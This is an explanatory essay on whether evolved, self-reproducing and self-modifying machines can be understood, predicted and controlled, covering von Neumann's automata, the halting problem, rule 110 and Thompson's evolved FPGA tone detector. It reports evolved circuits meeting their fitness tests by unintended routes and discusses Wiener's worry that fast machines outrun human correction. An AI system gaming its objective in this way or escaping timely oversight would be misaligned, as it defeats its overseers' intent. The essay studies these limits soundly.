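# Self-assembling, self-modifying and evolved machines, and whether their designers can still understand, predict and control them

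## What is claimed, and how engineers keep machines predictable

Engineers usually decide what each part of a machine will be, where it will sit and what it will connect to. A smaller number of machines are made in other ways. In some, the parts assemble themselves by following simple local rules. Others are designed by a computer search modelled on biological evolution, which makes varied copies of candidate designs, scores them and keeps the better ones. Some programs rewrite their own code. Researchers have studied such systems since the 1940s, at first on paper and later in circuits, DNA, robots and software. They still disagree about whether some of the results, such as robots made of living cells, count as machines.

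Work on machines that assemble, change or evolve themselves has come with the claim that such machines go beyond what people can engineer or understand. *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?*, a survey of circuits modelled on living things, describes the aim as replacing the human engineer with "a blind yet potentially more powerful one". Daniel Hillis, who co-founded the parallel-computer company Thinking Machines, said in an interview recorded in 2016, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, that he had evolved programs that sorted numbers far more efficiently than any he could write. He could read every line of them but could not explain why they worked.

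People still make this claim. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to design wireless chips, and The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes him: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." According to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), the layouts often defy intuition and outperform traditional chips. Deep learning is central to this kind of design and can be combined with a search modelled on evolution. The search proposes layouts, and a neural network predicts how each one will behave. Both statements about the chips come from the lead researcher or his employer, so they are better evidence of what people claim than of how far it is true.

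Sengupta makes two assertions in one sentence, and either could be true without the other. The general claim has four senses. Performance is whether the result beats the best human design on some stated measure. Explanation is whether a person can say why the machine's structure produces its behaviour. Prediction is whether a person can say in advance what the machine will do, including under untried inputs and conditions. Control is whether people can get the machine to do what they meant, and correct it when it doesn't.

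An evolved sorting network, a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps, can perform worse than a human design and still be predictable. The best 16-input network evolved in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) needed 61 steps, one more than the best human design. But a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts everything, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough to show whether it will sort every possible input correctly.

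Hillis did not say in the interview which experiment he had in mind. If it was this one, "more efficient than I could write" compares the evolved network with what Hillis himself could write, not with the 60-step network Green found in 1969. His point about explanation holds either way, and he gave a second example. Biologists know all of the few hundred nerve cells in the roundworm *C. elegans* and how they connect, but still cannot explain how the worm's nervous system works.

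### What predictability costs

Engineers seldom face this trouble with their own designs, and the reason lies in how they work. Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the report of a tone-detecting circuit that he evolved directly on a chip, starts from what design would take without any simplification. The designer would need a set of coupled differential equations covering the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and treated silicon, and would have to consider all of them at every stage. Nobody can do that. So designers follow three steps:

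1. Break the system into smaller parts that a person can understand individually.
2. Restrict the interactions between the parts, so that a person can understand those too.
3. Apply both steps again at higher and higher levels.

In a processor, the standard example, a few transistors make a logic gate, which turns one or two input bits into an output bit. Several gates make an adder, and adders and other blocks make an arithmetic unit. The adder's designer needs to know what each gate outputs for each input but can ignore the voltages inside it, and the arithmetic unit's designer can ignore the gates.

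Grouping a machine's parts reduces the number of interactions engineers have to consider. If any two of 100 parts may affect each other, there are 4,950 pairs to consider. If engineers sort the parts into ten groups of ten, and each group interacts with the others only as a unit, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in total. That is a tenth as many, and the reduction is much larger for effects that involve three or more parts at once.

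Thompson, Harvey and Husbands describe the drawbacks of each step in some detail in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. Breaking a system into parts works only when the parts interact little. Many complex systems have no such division, or none that anyone can see, so designers cannot use the method on them.

Restricting the interactions sacrifices more, because it suppresses behaviour the hardware actually has. A transistor can pass a whole range of currents, but the digital designer treats it as a switch and must keep it fully on or fully off except during the short moment of switching. Anything useful it might do in between is lost. During switching, the outputs are neither on nor off for a few billionths of a second. The usual remedy is a global clock, a regular signal that lets parts pass on their results only at each tick, once everything has settled. The designer then can't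 use the exact timing of signals to do useful work. Neighbouring components also disturb one another through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. The designer's model leaves out these disturbances, so the designer has to keep them from affecting the result.

The third step compounds the losses. Whatever one level hides is unavailable to every level above it.

These restrictions let engineers both predict and explain a machine's behaviour, because the division into modules that makes the behaviour calculable also explains how the machine works. Without the restrictions, there is no guarantee that engineers can do both.

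Human designers can also escape the restrictions. Thompson and colleagues themselves point to analogue chips designed by Carver Mead, among them a "silicon retina", whose transistors mostly operate below the voltage at which a digital designer would count them as on. The drawbacks therefore belong to one method of design, though a very successful one. In a stronger form of the argument, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesise in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods stay within limited regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it, so an evolutionary search might find better designs elsewhere. The unexplored part presumably holds a great many bad circuits as well.

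### An evolutionary algorithm in four bits

An evolutionary algorithm needs none of the three steps. It starts with a population of genotypes, strings of symbols that each encode a candidate design. It builds each design and scores its behaviour with a fitness function. It then copies the genotypes with high scores, changes some symbols in the copies at random (mutation), often combines parts of two parents (crossover), and scores the new generation.

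Suppose someone wants a circuit with two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". Two inputs have four possible combinations, so four output bits describe the circuit's behaviour completely and can serve as the genotype. The target is 0110, and the fitness function counts how many of the four bits match it.

| Inputs | Target (XOR) | OR | AND |
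|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the random starting population contains AND (0001), a circuit that always outputs 0 (0000, which scores 2) and OR (0111). OR has the highest score, so the algorithm copies it and flips one randomly chosen bit in each copy. Three of the four possible flips give 1111, 0011 and 0101, which each score 2. The fourth gives 0110, which is XOR, so each copy has a one in four chance of solving the problem. With ten copies, the chance that at least one solves it is about 94%.

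The search depends on partial credit. If the fitness function gave a point only for a perfect table, OR would score zero like every other wrong table, and the algorithm would be guessing among sixteen strings. Partly for this reason, Hillis scored his sorting networks by the percentage of cases they sorted correctly. Partial credit can also lead a search into a dead end. His early runs tended to settle on reasonable networks that were hard to improve without first making them worse. This cannot happen in the XOR example, because each bit contributes to the score independently.

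Selection depended only on each candidate's outputs. In this example the genotype was the behaviour, so candidates had no internal structure to examine. If the genotype instead describes gates and wires, many different circuits will produce 0110. One of them feeds the outputs of an OR gate and a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output reversed) into an AND gate, and an engineer can easily read it as "at least one, but not both". Another might have thirty gates, with signals looping back on themselves, and happen to settle on the same four outputs. Both circuits score 4, because the score measures only the outputs. Thompson writes that selection in his own experiment acted on the overall behaviour "and on no other criterion". A designer who wants a small or readable circuit has to build that preference into the score or the encoding, and otherwise gets one only by luck.

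Prediction is easy in the example because the fitness function tests every row of the table. A circuit with 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion rows, so the fitness function can test only a tiny share of them, and nothing has selected for good behaviour on the rest. Control is also easy in the example because the target table is exactly what the designer wants. Usually the score only approximates what the designer wants, so a circuit can score well without doing what was intended. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that was meant to generate its own oscillation but reached the desired frequency by picking up signals radiated by a nearby computer.

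Thompson and colleagues also identify the large number of trials as the main burden of the evolutionary approach, and simulation does not always help, because an adequate simulation may take as long as testing the real thing. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* calls genetic algorithms (the most common kind of evolutionary algorithm) superb for open-ended exploration, but no better than rival methods at deliberate, long-term design, which is what most people mean by engineering. It argues from principle, not from experiments, that the conditions that let adaptation work so well in the wild do not hold in an engineer's studio. If that is right, it weakens the claim about performance, but it does not change how well evolved designs can be explained, predicted or controlled, since a mediocre design can be as hard to understand as a brilliant one. Even the ambitious *Quo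 Vadis Evolvable Hardware?* suggests that the ideal may be for people to make the initial design and for the hardware to adapt from there.

### What the designer still specifies

Self-assembling, evolved and self-modifying machines each leave a different part of the job to the designer, though people often discuss them together.

In self-assembly, the designer specifies the parts and the local rules they follow. *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?* describes a system close to this, the BioWatch, which counts minutes and seconds. It has four cells with identical hardware, and each cell stores the program for the whole watch. A cell works out its position in the row and runs the part of the program for that position. When a cell fails, the watch bypasses it, the cells to its right take on new positions, and a spare cell at the end comes into use. The cells are physically fixed on the chip, so only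 the division of labour is self-organised, with nothing outside the cells assigning their roles. The outcome is unsurprising because the designers wrote the rules to produce a watch.

In evolution, the designer specifies the fitness function and how a genotype encodes a design. The Firefly machine, from the same survey, runs on local rules like the BioWatch, but no one wrote its rules. It is a row of 56 cells, each either 0 or 1. Each cell has its own eight-bit table, which gives its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The task is for the whole row to end up flashing in unison, all 0s and then all 1s, from any random start. The designers set this task, and an evolutionary algorithm running in the hardware itself found tables that solved it. A 16-input sorting network can be tested on every possible input, but Firefly has 2^56 possible starting patterns, roughly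 72 million billion, which is too many to test.

In self-modification, the designer specifies the first version of the program and the rule for accepting changes. For example, the program might propose an edit to its own source code, run a set of tests and adopt the edit if the tests pass. This resembles evolution with a population of one, except that the program can also edit the code that proposes edits, whereas the copying and scoring code in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm stays the same throughout. In the strongest case, the program can edit the acceptance rule too, so the first version is the only thing the designer has fixed for certain.

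This affects how far engineers can rely on a test. They can freeze an evolved circuit and examine it for as long as necessary before anyone depends on it. *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?* likewise distinguishes between static configurations, which a configurable chip loads once and keeps, and dynamic ones, which can change while the chip is running. Tests of a static design remain valid as long as the hardware and its surroundings stay the same. If a machine keeps changing itself, test results apply only to the version tested, and any assurance about later versions has to come from the rule for accepting changes.

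## The first theories of self-building machines and of the limits of prediction, 1948 to 1985

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a September 1948 lecture, John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on early electronic computers, asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He reasoned that a machine would seem to need a complete description of the machine it was building, plus the equipment to carry out that description, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

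Nobody understood organisms well enough to settle the question from biology, so von Neumann imagined machines that he could specify completely. About a dozen kinds of elementary part float in a large reservoir, in practically unlimited numbers. Some pass on signals, some are rigid girders, some contract like muscles, and others weld parts together or cut them apart. A machine made of these parts floats among them, picks up the ones it needs and assembles them.

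### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann gave a fuller account in lectures in December 1949. After his death, Arthur Burks edited them for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The machine has three working parts and a description, where φ(X) denotes the description of any machine X. The description is a chain of rigid pieces, on which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.

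- The constructor A reads φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier B duplicates any description without acting on its contents.
- The controller C switches A and B on in the right order.

Suppose A+B+C carries φ(X). The controller, C, first has B turn φ(X) into two copies. It then has A build X, which uses up one copy. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair. None of these steps depends on what X is, so X can be A+B+C itself. A+B+C carrying φ(A+B+C) then produces another A+B+C carrying φ(A+B+C), which can repeat the process. Burks points out that the parent has used up its description. If B makes three copies, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

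The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions for A and once as a text for B to copy. The copying prevents an infinite regress. If A had to build the offspring's description as well as its body, φ would have to contain a description of φ, which would contain another, and so on. B needs no description of φ, because it can copy a chain of 1s and 0s link by link without interpreting it. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He added that a natural gene, unlike the machine's description, probably holds only general cues and not a complete description of the organism.

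The floating parts were awkward to treat mathematically. Von Neumann moved the problem, at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, to a cellular automaton, in this case an endless grid of square cells that each have 29 possible states and communicate with their four neighbours. He stopped work on the manuscript in about 1953, and Burks later showed how to complete the design.

### Heritable change and a threshold of complexity

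Growing crystals also make more of themselves, but nobody counts them as self-reproducing in an interesting sense. Von Neumann wanted offspring that could differ from their parents and pass the difference on. So he added a part D, which can be any machine, and gave the whole machine the description φ(A+B+C+D). Each generation then builds a D alongside the reproductive parts. The effect of changing one element at random depends on which element it is.

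| Place of the change | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| The working A, B or C | The machine can't reproduce itself completely |
| The description of A, B or C | The machine has offspring, but they are sterile |
| The description of D | The offspring make a different part, D′, and pass the change on |

D can vary in this way because reproduction does not depend on it. A change to the working D alone would not pass to the offspring, since A builds the offspring from the description. Because D can vary, a self-reproducing machine could also serve as a factory for other goods, an idea that *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, traces to von Neumann.

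He concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build their equals, or successors that can do more than they can. He wrote that above this level the process could become "explosive". He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the minimum.

Von Neumann presented this as a conjecture. By "complication" he meant roughly the difficulty of what a machine can do, and he had no way to measure it. He also expected the number to depend on how one defines the parts. His construction establishes that a machine can build its equal. Machine A can also build something larger than itself, but only from a larger description, which in this construction comes from outside. For complexity to grow unaided, mutations would have to improve the D section of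 the description, and selection would have to favour the improvements. Von Neumann described no such selection. In his later manuscript he listed evolution towards more complicated and more efficient machines as the last of five questions, and said that it needed a clearer formulation, especially of "efficiency".

The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* interpret the threshold as the minimum for evolution through inherited variation, rather than for copying alone. On that reading, clusters of frog cells that replicate by gathering loose cells into new clusters could still fall below it, because they carry no description of the cluster that could mutate. Digital organisms, which are programs that copy their own code with occasional errors, could exceed it.

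Self-reproduction alone does not make a machine harder to explain or predict. If the copying is perfect, a designer who chose every element of A, B and C can say what the thousandth copy will do. Mutation changes this because it produces D′, which nobody chose.

### Whether a program can surprise its author

An older argument held that machines could not surprise their makers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what to expect of them. He thought the opposite view rested on the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact immediately grasps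 all its consequences.

Turing's reply shows that a machine can follow its orders exactly and still do something that nobody foresaw. It doesn't show that the machine originates anything, and he accepted that a critic might credit the surprise to a creative act by Turing himself. In the same paper he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

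Ten years later the dispute turned to control. Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may in principle be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried that they would understand too late. A machine that works much faster than people may finish its task long before anyone knows how it did so, and by the time they know, criticism is useless.

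An off switch does not solve this, because operators also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared operators without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. In another example, a factory's program maximises bottle production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

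Wiener cited checkers programs as evidence that machines were already beyond their makers' full control. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known one, put the time at 8 or 10 hours in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that people thought were relevant to the game. The program had to work out how much weight each feature deserved and whether it should count for or against a position, because Samuel did not know.

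Samuel still controlled the checkers program that beat him. He could stop it or rewrite it, and it could do nothing except play checkers. The example shows that a program can outplay its designer. Wiener's claim about control rests instead on his argument about speed, which applies even to a machine that learns nothing, such as the bottle factory.

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and does not work by magic. He argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

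This argument is sound as an account of where a program's behaviour comes from, but it doesn't show that the programmer can foresee that behaviour or will like it. Samuel gave his own program a procedure for finding weights without knowing which weights it would find, and the factory owner's own instruction produced the surplus bottles. Wiener advised people who cannot intervene in time to make quite sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. That advice matters more if machines do only what people put into them, as Samuel held. Samuel was not persuaded. Years later his *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, still referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

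### What the halting problem rules out

More careful calculation would have removed the kind of surprise that Turing described in 1950. He had already found a limit that no amount of care removes, in a proof of 1936 that later authors put in its now familiar form. The halting problem asks for a single program H that takes any program p and any input x, and always answers correctly whether p will eventually stop when it runs on x. No such program exists. To prove it, suppose that H does exist and use it to write another program, K:

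1. K takes a program p as its input and asks H whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers that p would stop, K runs for ever. If H answers that p would run for ever, K stops.
3. Now give K its own text. If H answers that K will stop, K runs for ever. If H answers that K will run for ever, K stops. H is wrong in both cases.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "outputs 0 for every input". Suppose that a program q has such a property and that a program which never stops lacks it. (If a program which never stops has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether p stops on x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then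 does whatever q does. The new program has the property if p stops, because it then computes the same thing as q, and lacks the property if p runs for ever, because it then never stops either. A perfect test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, so no perfect test exists.

The theorems rule out a general method for predicting what every program will do, but they leave open proofs about particular programs, including evolved or self-modifying ones. Similarly, no general method can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, but anyone can solve x + 2 = 5. A few particular programs are intractable, though engineers seldom need them. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics will run forever if there is none, but if the axioms are consistent, they can't prove that it will.

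The theorems also apply to hand-written code. Neither proof depends on where p came from, so neither shows that an evolved program is less predictable than the same code written by a person.

The theorems do not apply to many restricted programs, because the proofs assume unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no further input has at most 2^n states. After 2^n steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. Whether it stops can therefore be decided in principle, but for a large machine this would take too long, since 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Other restrictions make the question easy to answer. Hillis's sorting networks, for example, always finish because each is a fixed list of steps.

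Designers can also reject whatever they cannot verify. A checking program that answers either "proved" or "don't know" does not contradict Rice's theorem. An engineer who accepts only proved programs will reject some good ones, but every accepted program will meet the specification. The Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, relies on this approach. Rice's theorem does rule out a filter that could correctly classify every program an unrestricted search might produce as good or bad, without ever answering "don't know".

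Von Neumann suspected a related limit on explanation. A statement of what a simple machine does is usually shorter than its wiring diagram, but he thought the reverse might hold for a very complicated machine. He suggested that the simplest definition of how people see that two shapes are alike might be the connection pattern of the visual part of the brain, in which case no shorter explanation would exist. In a comment that Burks prints in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the logician Kurt Gödel offered the universal Turing machine, which can run any program, as the limiting case. No procedure predicts everything it will do, so a complete description of its behaviour would have to list every instance and would be infinite. This supports von Neumann's suspicion in the infinite case, but von Neumann had no proof for a finite object such as a brain.

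### An eight-entry rule with no known shortcut

Even when a question certainly has an answer, finding it may take as long as waiting for it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that this is common, and he worked mainly with cellular automata much simpler than von Neumann's. The elementary ones are rows of 0s and 1s that update step by step like the Firefly machine's, except that every cell uses the same table. One of them, rule 110, has this table:

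| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row of the table is 110 written in binary. Starting from a single 1, the pattern grows to the left: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, 1110011. The table is simple enough for a child to apply, but for an arbitrary starting row, nobody knows a much quicker way to find the row a million steps later than to apply the table a million times.

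Under Rule 90, by contrast, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the row starts with a single 1, then after any number of steps that is a power of two it contains exactly two 1s, one on each side of the starting point, at a distance in cells equal to the number of steps. Anyone can therefore write down the state after 1,048,576 (2^20) steps without simulating any of them.

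*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines an automaton as computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after n steps is to run it for n steps. Wolfram's conjecture that most systems are like this remains unproven, partly because the idea is hard to state exactly. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) says that a robust formal definition was still lacking, and proposes one in which any computation of the nth state must follow approximately the same path as computing all the states before it.

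The firmest result about rule 110 is that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. Questions about its eventual behaviour, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear, are therefore undecidable in general, like the halting problem. Some starting rows are still easy to predict, such as a row of 0s, which never changes.

Irreducibility limits prediction less than undecidability does, because running the automaton for n steps always gives the nth state. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that a faster computer can still perform the same steps sooner. Engineers can therefore forecast a slow machine by simulating it on a fast one, provided they know its starting state and inputs. They lose that advantage when the machine is as fast as their simulator, which is close to the situation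 Wiener feared. Rule 110 also shows that an explanation may help little with prediction, since its table describes the mechanism completely but someone who knows the table still has to run the steps.

### Coarser predictions

People seldom need to know the state of every cell. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. Each of its roughly 10^25 molecules follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the air's pressure obeys simple laws.

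In their 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such laws in the elementary automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and searched for a rule governing the symbols. Converting the starting row into symbols and then running the new rule must give exactly the same result as running the original automaton and then converting its final row.

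Rule 146, which Wolfram placed among the chaotic automata, illustrates the method. A cell becomes 1 if the neighbourhood was 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The method divides the row into blocks of three cells and writes 1 for the block 111 and 0 for every other block. Three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row, because no other overlapping neighbourhoods produce them. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. So a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start. The symbols therefore follow their own rule, in which a 1 remains only if both its neighbours are 1s.

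Under that rule, solid stretches of 1s are easy to predict. Each loses one block at each end every three steps until it is gone. The prediction is exact, but it doesn't cover the irregular pattern that keeps changing around them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained rules for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that coarse-graining turned even rule 110 into a much simpler, predictable system. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents, which are the same rules with left and right or 0 and 1 swapped. Rule 30 is an awkward exception because it is one of Wolfram's standard examples of irreducibility. In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability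 of complex systems*, the two physicists argued that the probability of finding a coarse-grained rule approaches 1 as the blocks get larger.

The count shows that an irreducible system can still be predictable at some level, but it doesn't measure how useful the predictions are. A coarse-grained rule is only as useful as the information it keeps. Writing 0 for every block, for example, would pass the test for any automaton but predict nothing.

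No single molecule affects the air pressure in an office, but von Neumann observed in 1948 that one wrong step in a computing machine can spoil the entire result. He estimated that nearly 30% of steps were of this kind. Coarse predictions may be enough for a machine's temperature or average load, but useless for a program whose output depends on one bit.

Engineers can sometimes design a machine so that they need only a rough prediction of what will disturb it. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss doubted that any designer could foresee all the disturbances that a nervous system survives. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only their general type. An electrical machine that works whenever every resistor is within 10% of its design value will survive any disturbance that keeps the resistors in that range, even one that nobody foresaw.

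He also calculated how reliable three copies of an unreliable machine could be when working together. A machine that makes one error in 10^10 operations would make about 100 errors in a problem of 10^12 operations, which would make it useless for that problem. If three such machines compared results after every operation and continued with the majority's answer, they would go wrong only if two of them erred on the same operation, which would happen in about one problem in 33 million. The calculation assumes that the machines err independently, whereas three copies of a circuit with the same design flaw would all give the same wrong answer.

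## Circuits evolved on real chips, 1996 to 2002

Von Neumann's designer could choose a tolerance, such as 10% on every resistor, and build a machine that worked anywhere within it. An evolutionary search produces such a tolerance only by luck, or if the fitness tests require it. In 1996 Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran a search whose tests required very little tolerance. It was the first to evolve the configuration of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) directly on the chip. An FPGA is a grid of small logic cells, and its rewritable configuration bits determine what each cell does and what it connects to.

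Researchers call this intrinsic evolution, because every candidate runs on the physical device. In extrinsic evolution, they simulate the candidates on a computer and build only the winner. Layzell (1998) writes in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that a simulated circuit is easy to analyse, because the simulation contains everything that can affect it. But adequate simulation is slow, and standard simulators are designed for components that work in conventional ways, so an unconventional circuit may fail when built.

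Simulation made an earlier circuit of Thompson's much easier to explain than the one he evolved on the real chip. He evolved an oscillator from 100 simulated logic gates, each of which responded in about a nanosecond. It oscillated at 4 kHz, so each cycle took about 250,000 times as long as one gate's response. Analysis of the simulation showed that the circuit produced two fast oscillations of almost equal frequency, which drifted in and out of step at the slow rate.

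### A tone detector with no clock

The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a 64 by 64 array of cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell takes inputs from its four neighbours and can compute any logical function of two inputs, or use one input to choose between two others. It sends each neighbour either its own result or a signal that has arrived from another side, so it can also serve as a wire. Eighteen bits describe a cell, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. The algorithm could try any string because no setting of these bits could damage the chip.

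The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches back and forth between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Thompson wanted the output to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor that together take a known time to charge, but he supplied neither. The cells respond in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish intervals about five orders of magnitude longer than the delay of any of its parts. He writes that many people thought this would be impossible.

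The algorithm was ordinary. It began with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones to replace the rest. On average, the best string had about twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The algorithm combined two parents with a probability of 0.7 and mutated each bit at a rate that averaged 2.7 mutations per string.

To score a circuit, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. For each tone an integrator added up the output voltage over the half second. Apart from a constant factor, the score was:

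|k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings)|

The score rises as the average outputs for the two tones move apart, in either direction. Thompson set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973. These constants differ by less than 1%, but the search depended on that difference. The integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit merely copied its input to its output. With equal constants, these useless circuits scored a little above zero, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted the constants until copying scored zero. The search also needed partial credit. His earlier attempts, which measured only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, failed.

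| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steadily high for 1 kHz, still no steady output for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz but with rapid glitches |
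| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |
| 5,000 | No visible change; Thompson took this circuit as the final one |

The output reversed between generations 1,400 and 2,800, but this did not lower the score, which does not depend on the sign of the difference. Progress was also less steady than a reader might assume from a rising score, since the neat response to 1 kHz at generation 1,100 had gone by generation 1,400. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account, gives the circuit a "success rate" of more than 50% at that stage, but the experiment measured average voltages and did not count successes.

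Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Digital designers keep their gates fully on or fully off, but the fitness function did not require this. Even at generation 220, the output oscillated slightly just below the normal high voltage, faster than the chip can switch between logical states.

The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones to the circuits. Each of the 5,000 generations had 50 circuits to test, which made 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

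### The cells that mattered

Thompson first removed every cell and wire with no path to the output, which left about half of them. Then he used a program to find which cells affected the score. It picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1) and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another.

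Some cells in the top left corner had so little influence that the program could not detect the drop in performance from clamping any one of them, though the combined drop was obvious. After clamping each of these cells, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes to look for rare spikes. By his count, the remaining circuit had 32 cells.

Some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without changing the circuit's behaviour had no path to the output. Clamping one of these, in the top left corner, produced stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Another, at the bottom right, had a much larger effect. The circuit worked badly when he fixed this cell's result, although no other cell used that result. Two active signals also passed through the cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring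 or through electromagnetic coupling, which digital designers try to suppress.

Claims that the circuit outperformed human design are often based mainly on its small number of working cells. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer with the same problem would need significantly more silicon, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He reported no rival design made under the same restrictions, so his claim is an informed estimate rather than a measured result. The score did not reward small circuits. Thompson's explanation for the small size is that such searches tend to drift towards designs that most mutations don't harm, and a circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage.

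### How fragile the circuit was

The circuit also worked well at frequencies that Thompson had not tested during evolution. With the chip's case at 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts at every frequency he tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts at every one below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits the output pulsed, and it was low for more of the time as the frequency fell.

Temperature moved these boundaries. The temperature of the chip's case had varied by about 5 °C either way during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that 10 °C range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When hot, the circuit gave a steady output for 1 kHz, but for 10 kHz the output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When cold, it handled 10 kHz correctly, but the 1 kHz output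 occasionally pulsed high. This is roughly what one would expect, because the circuit's only way to measure time was the behaviour of its own components, which depends on temperature. Layzell points out that a 10 °C range is small by conventional standards.

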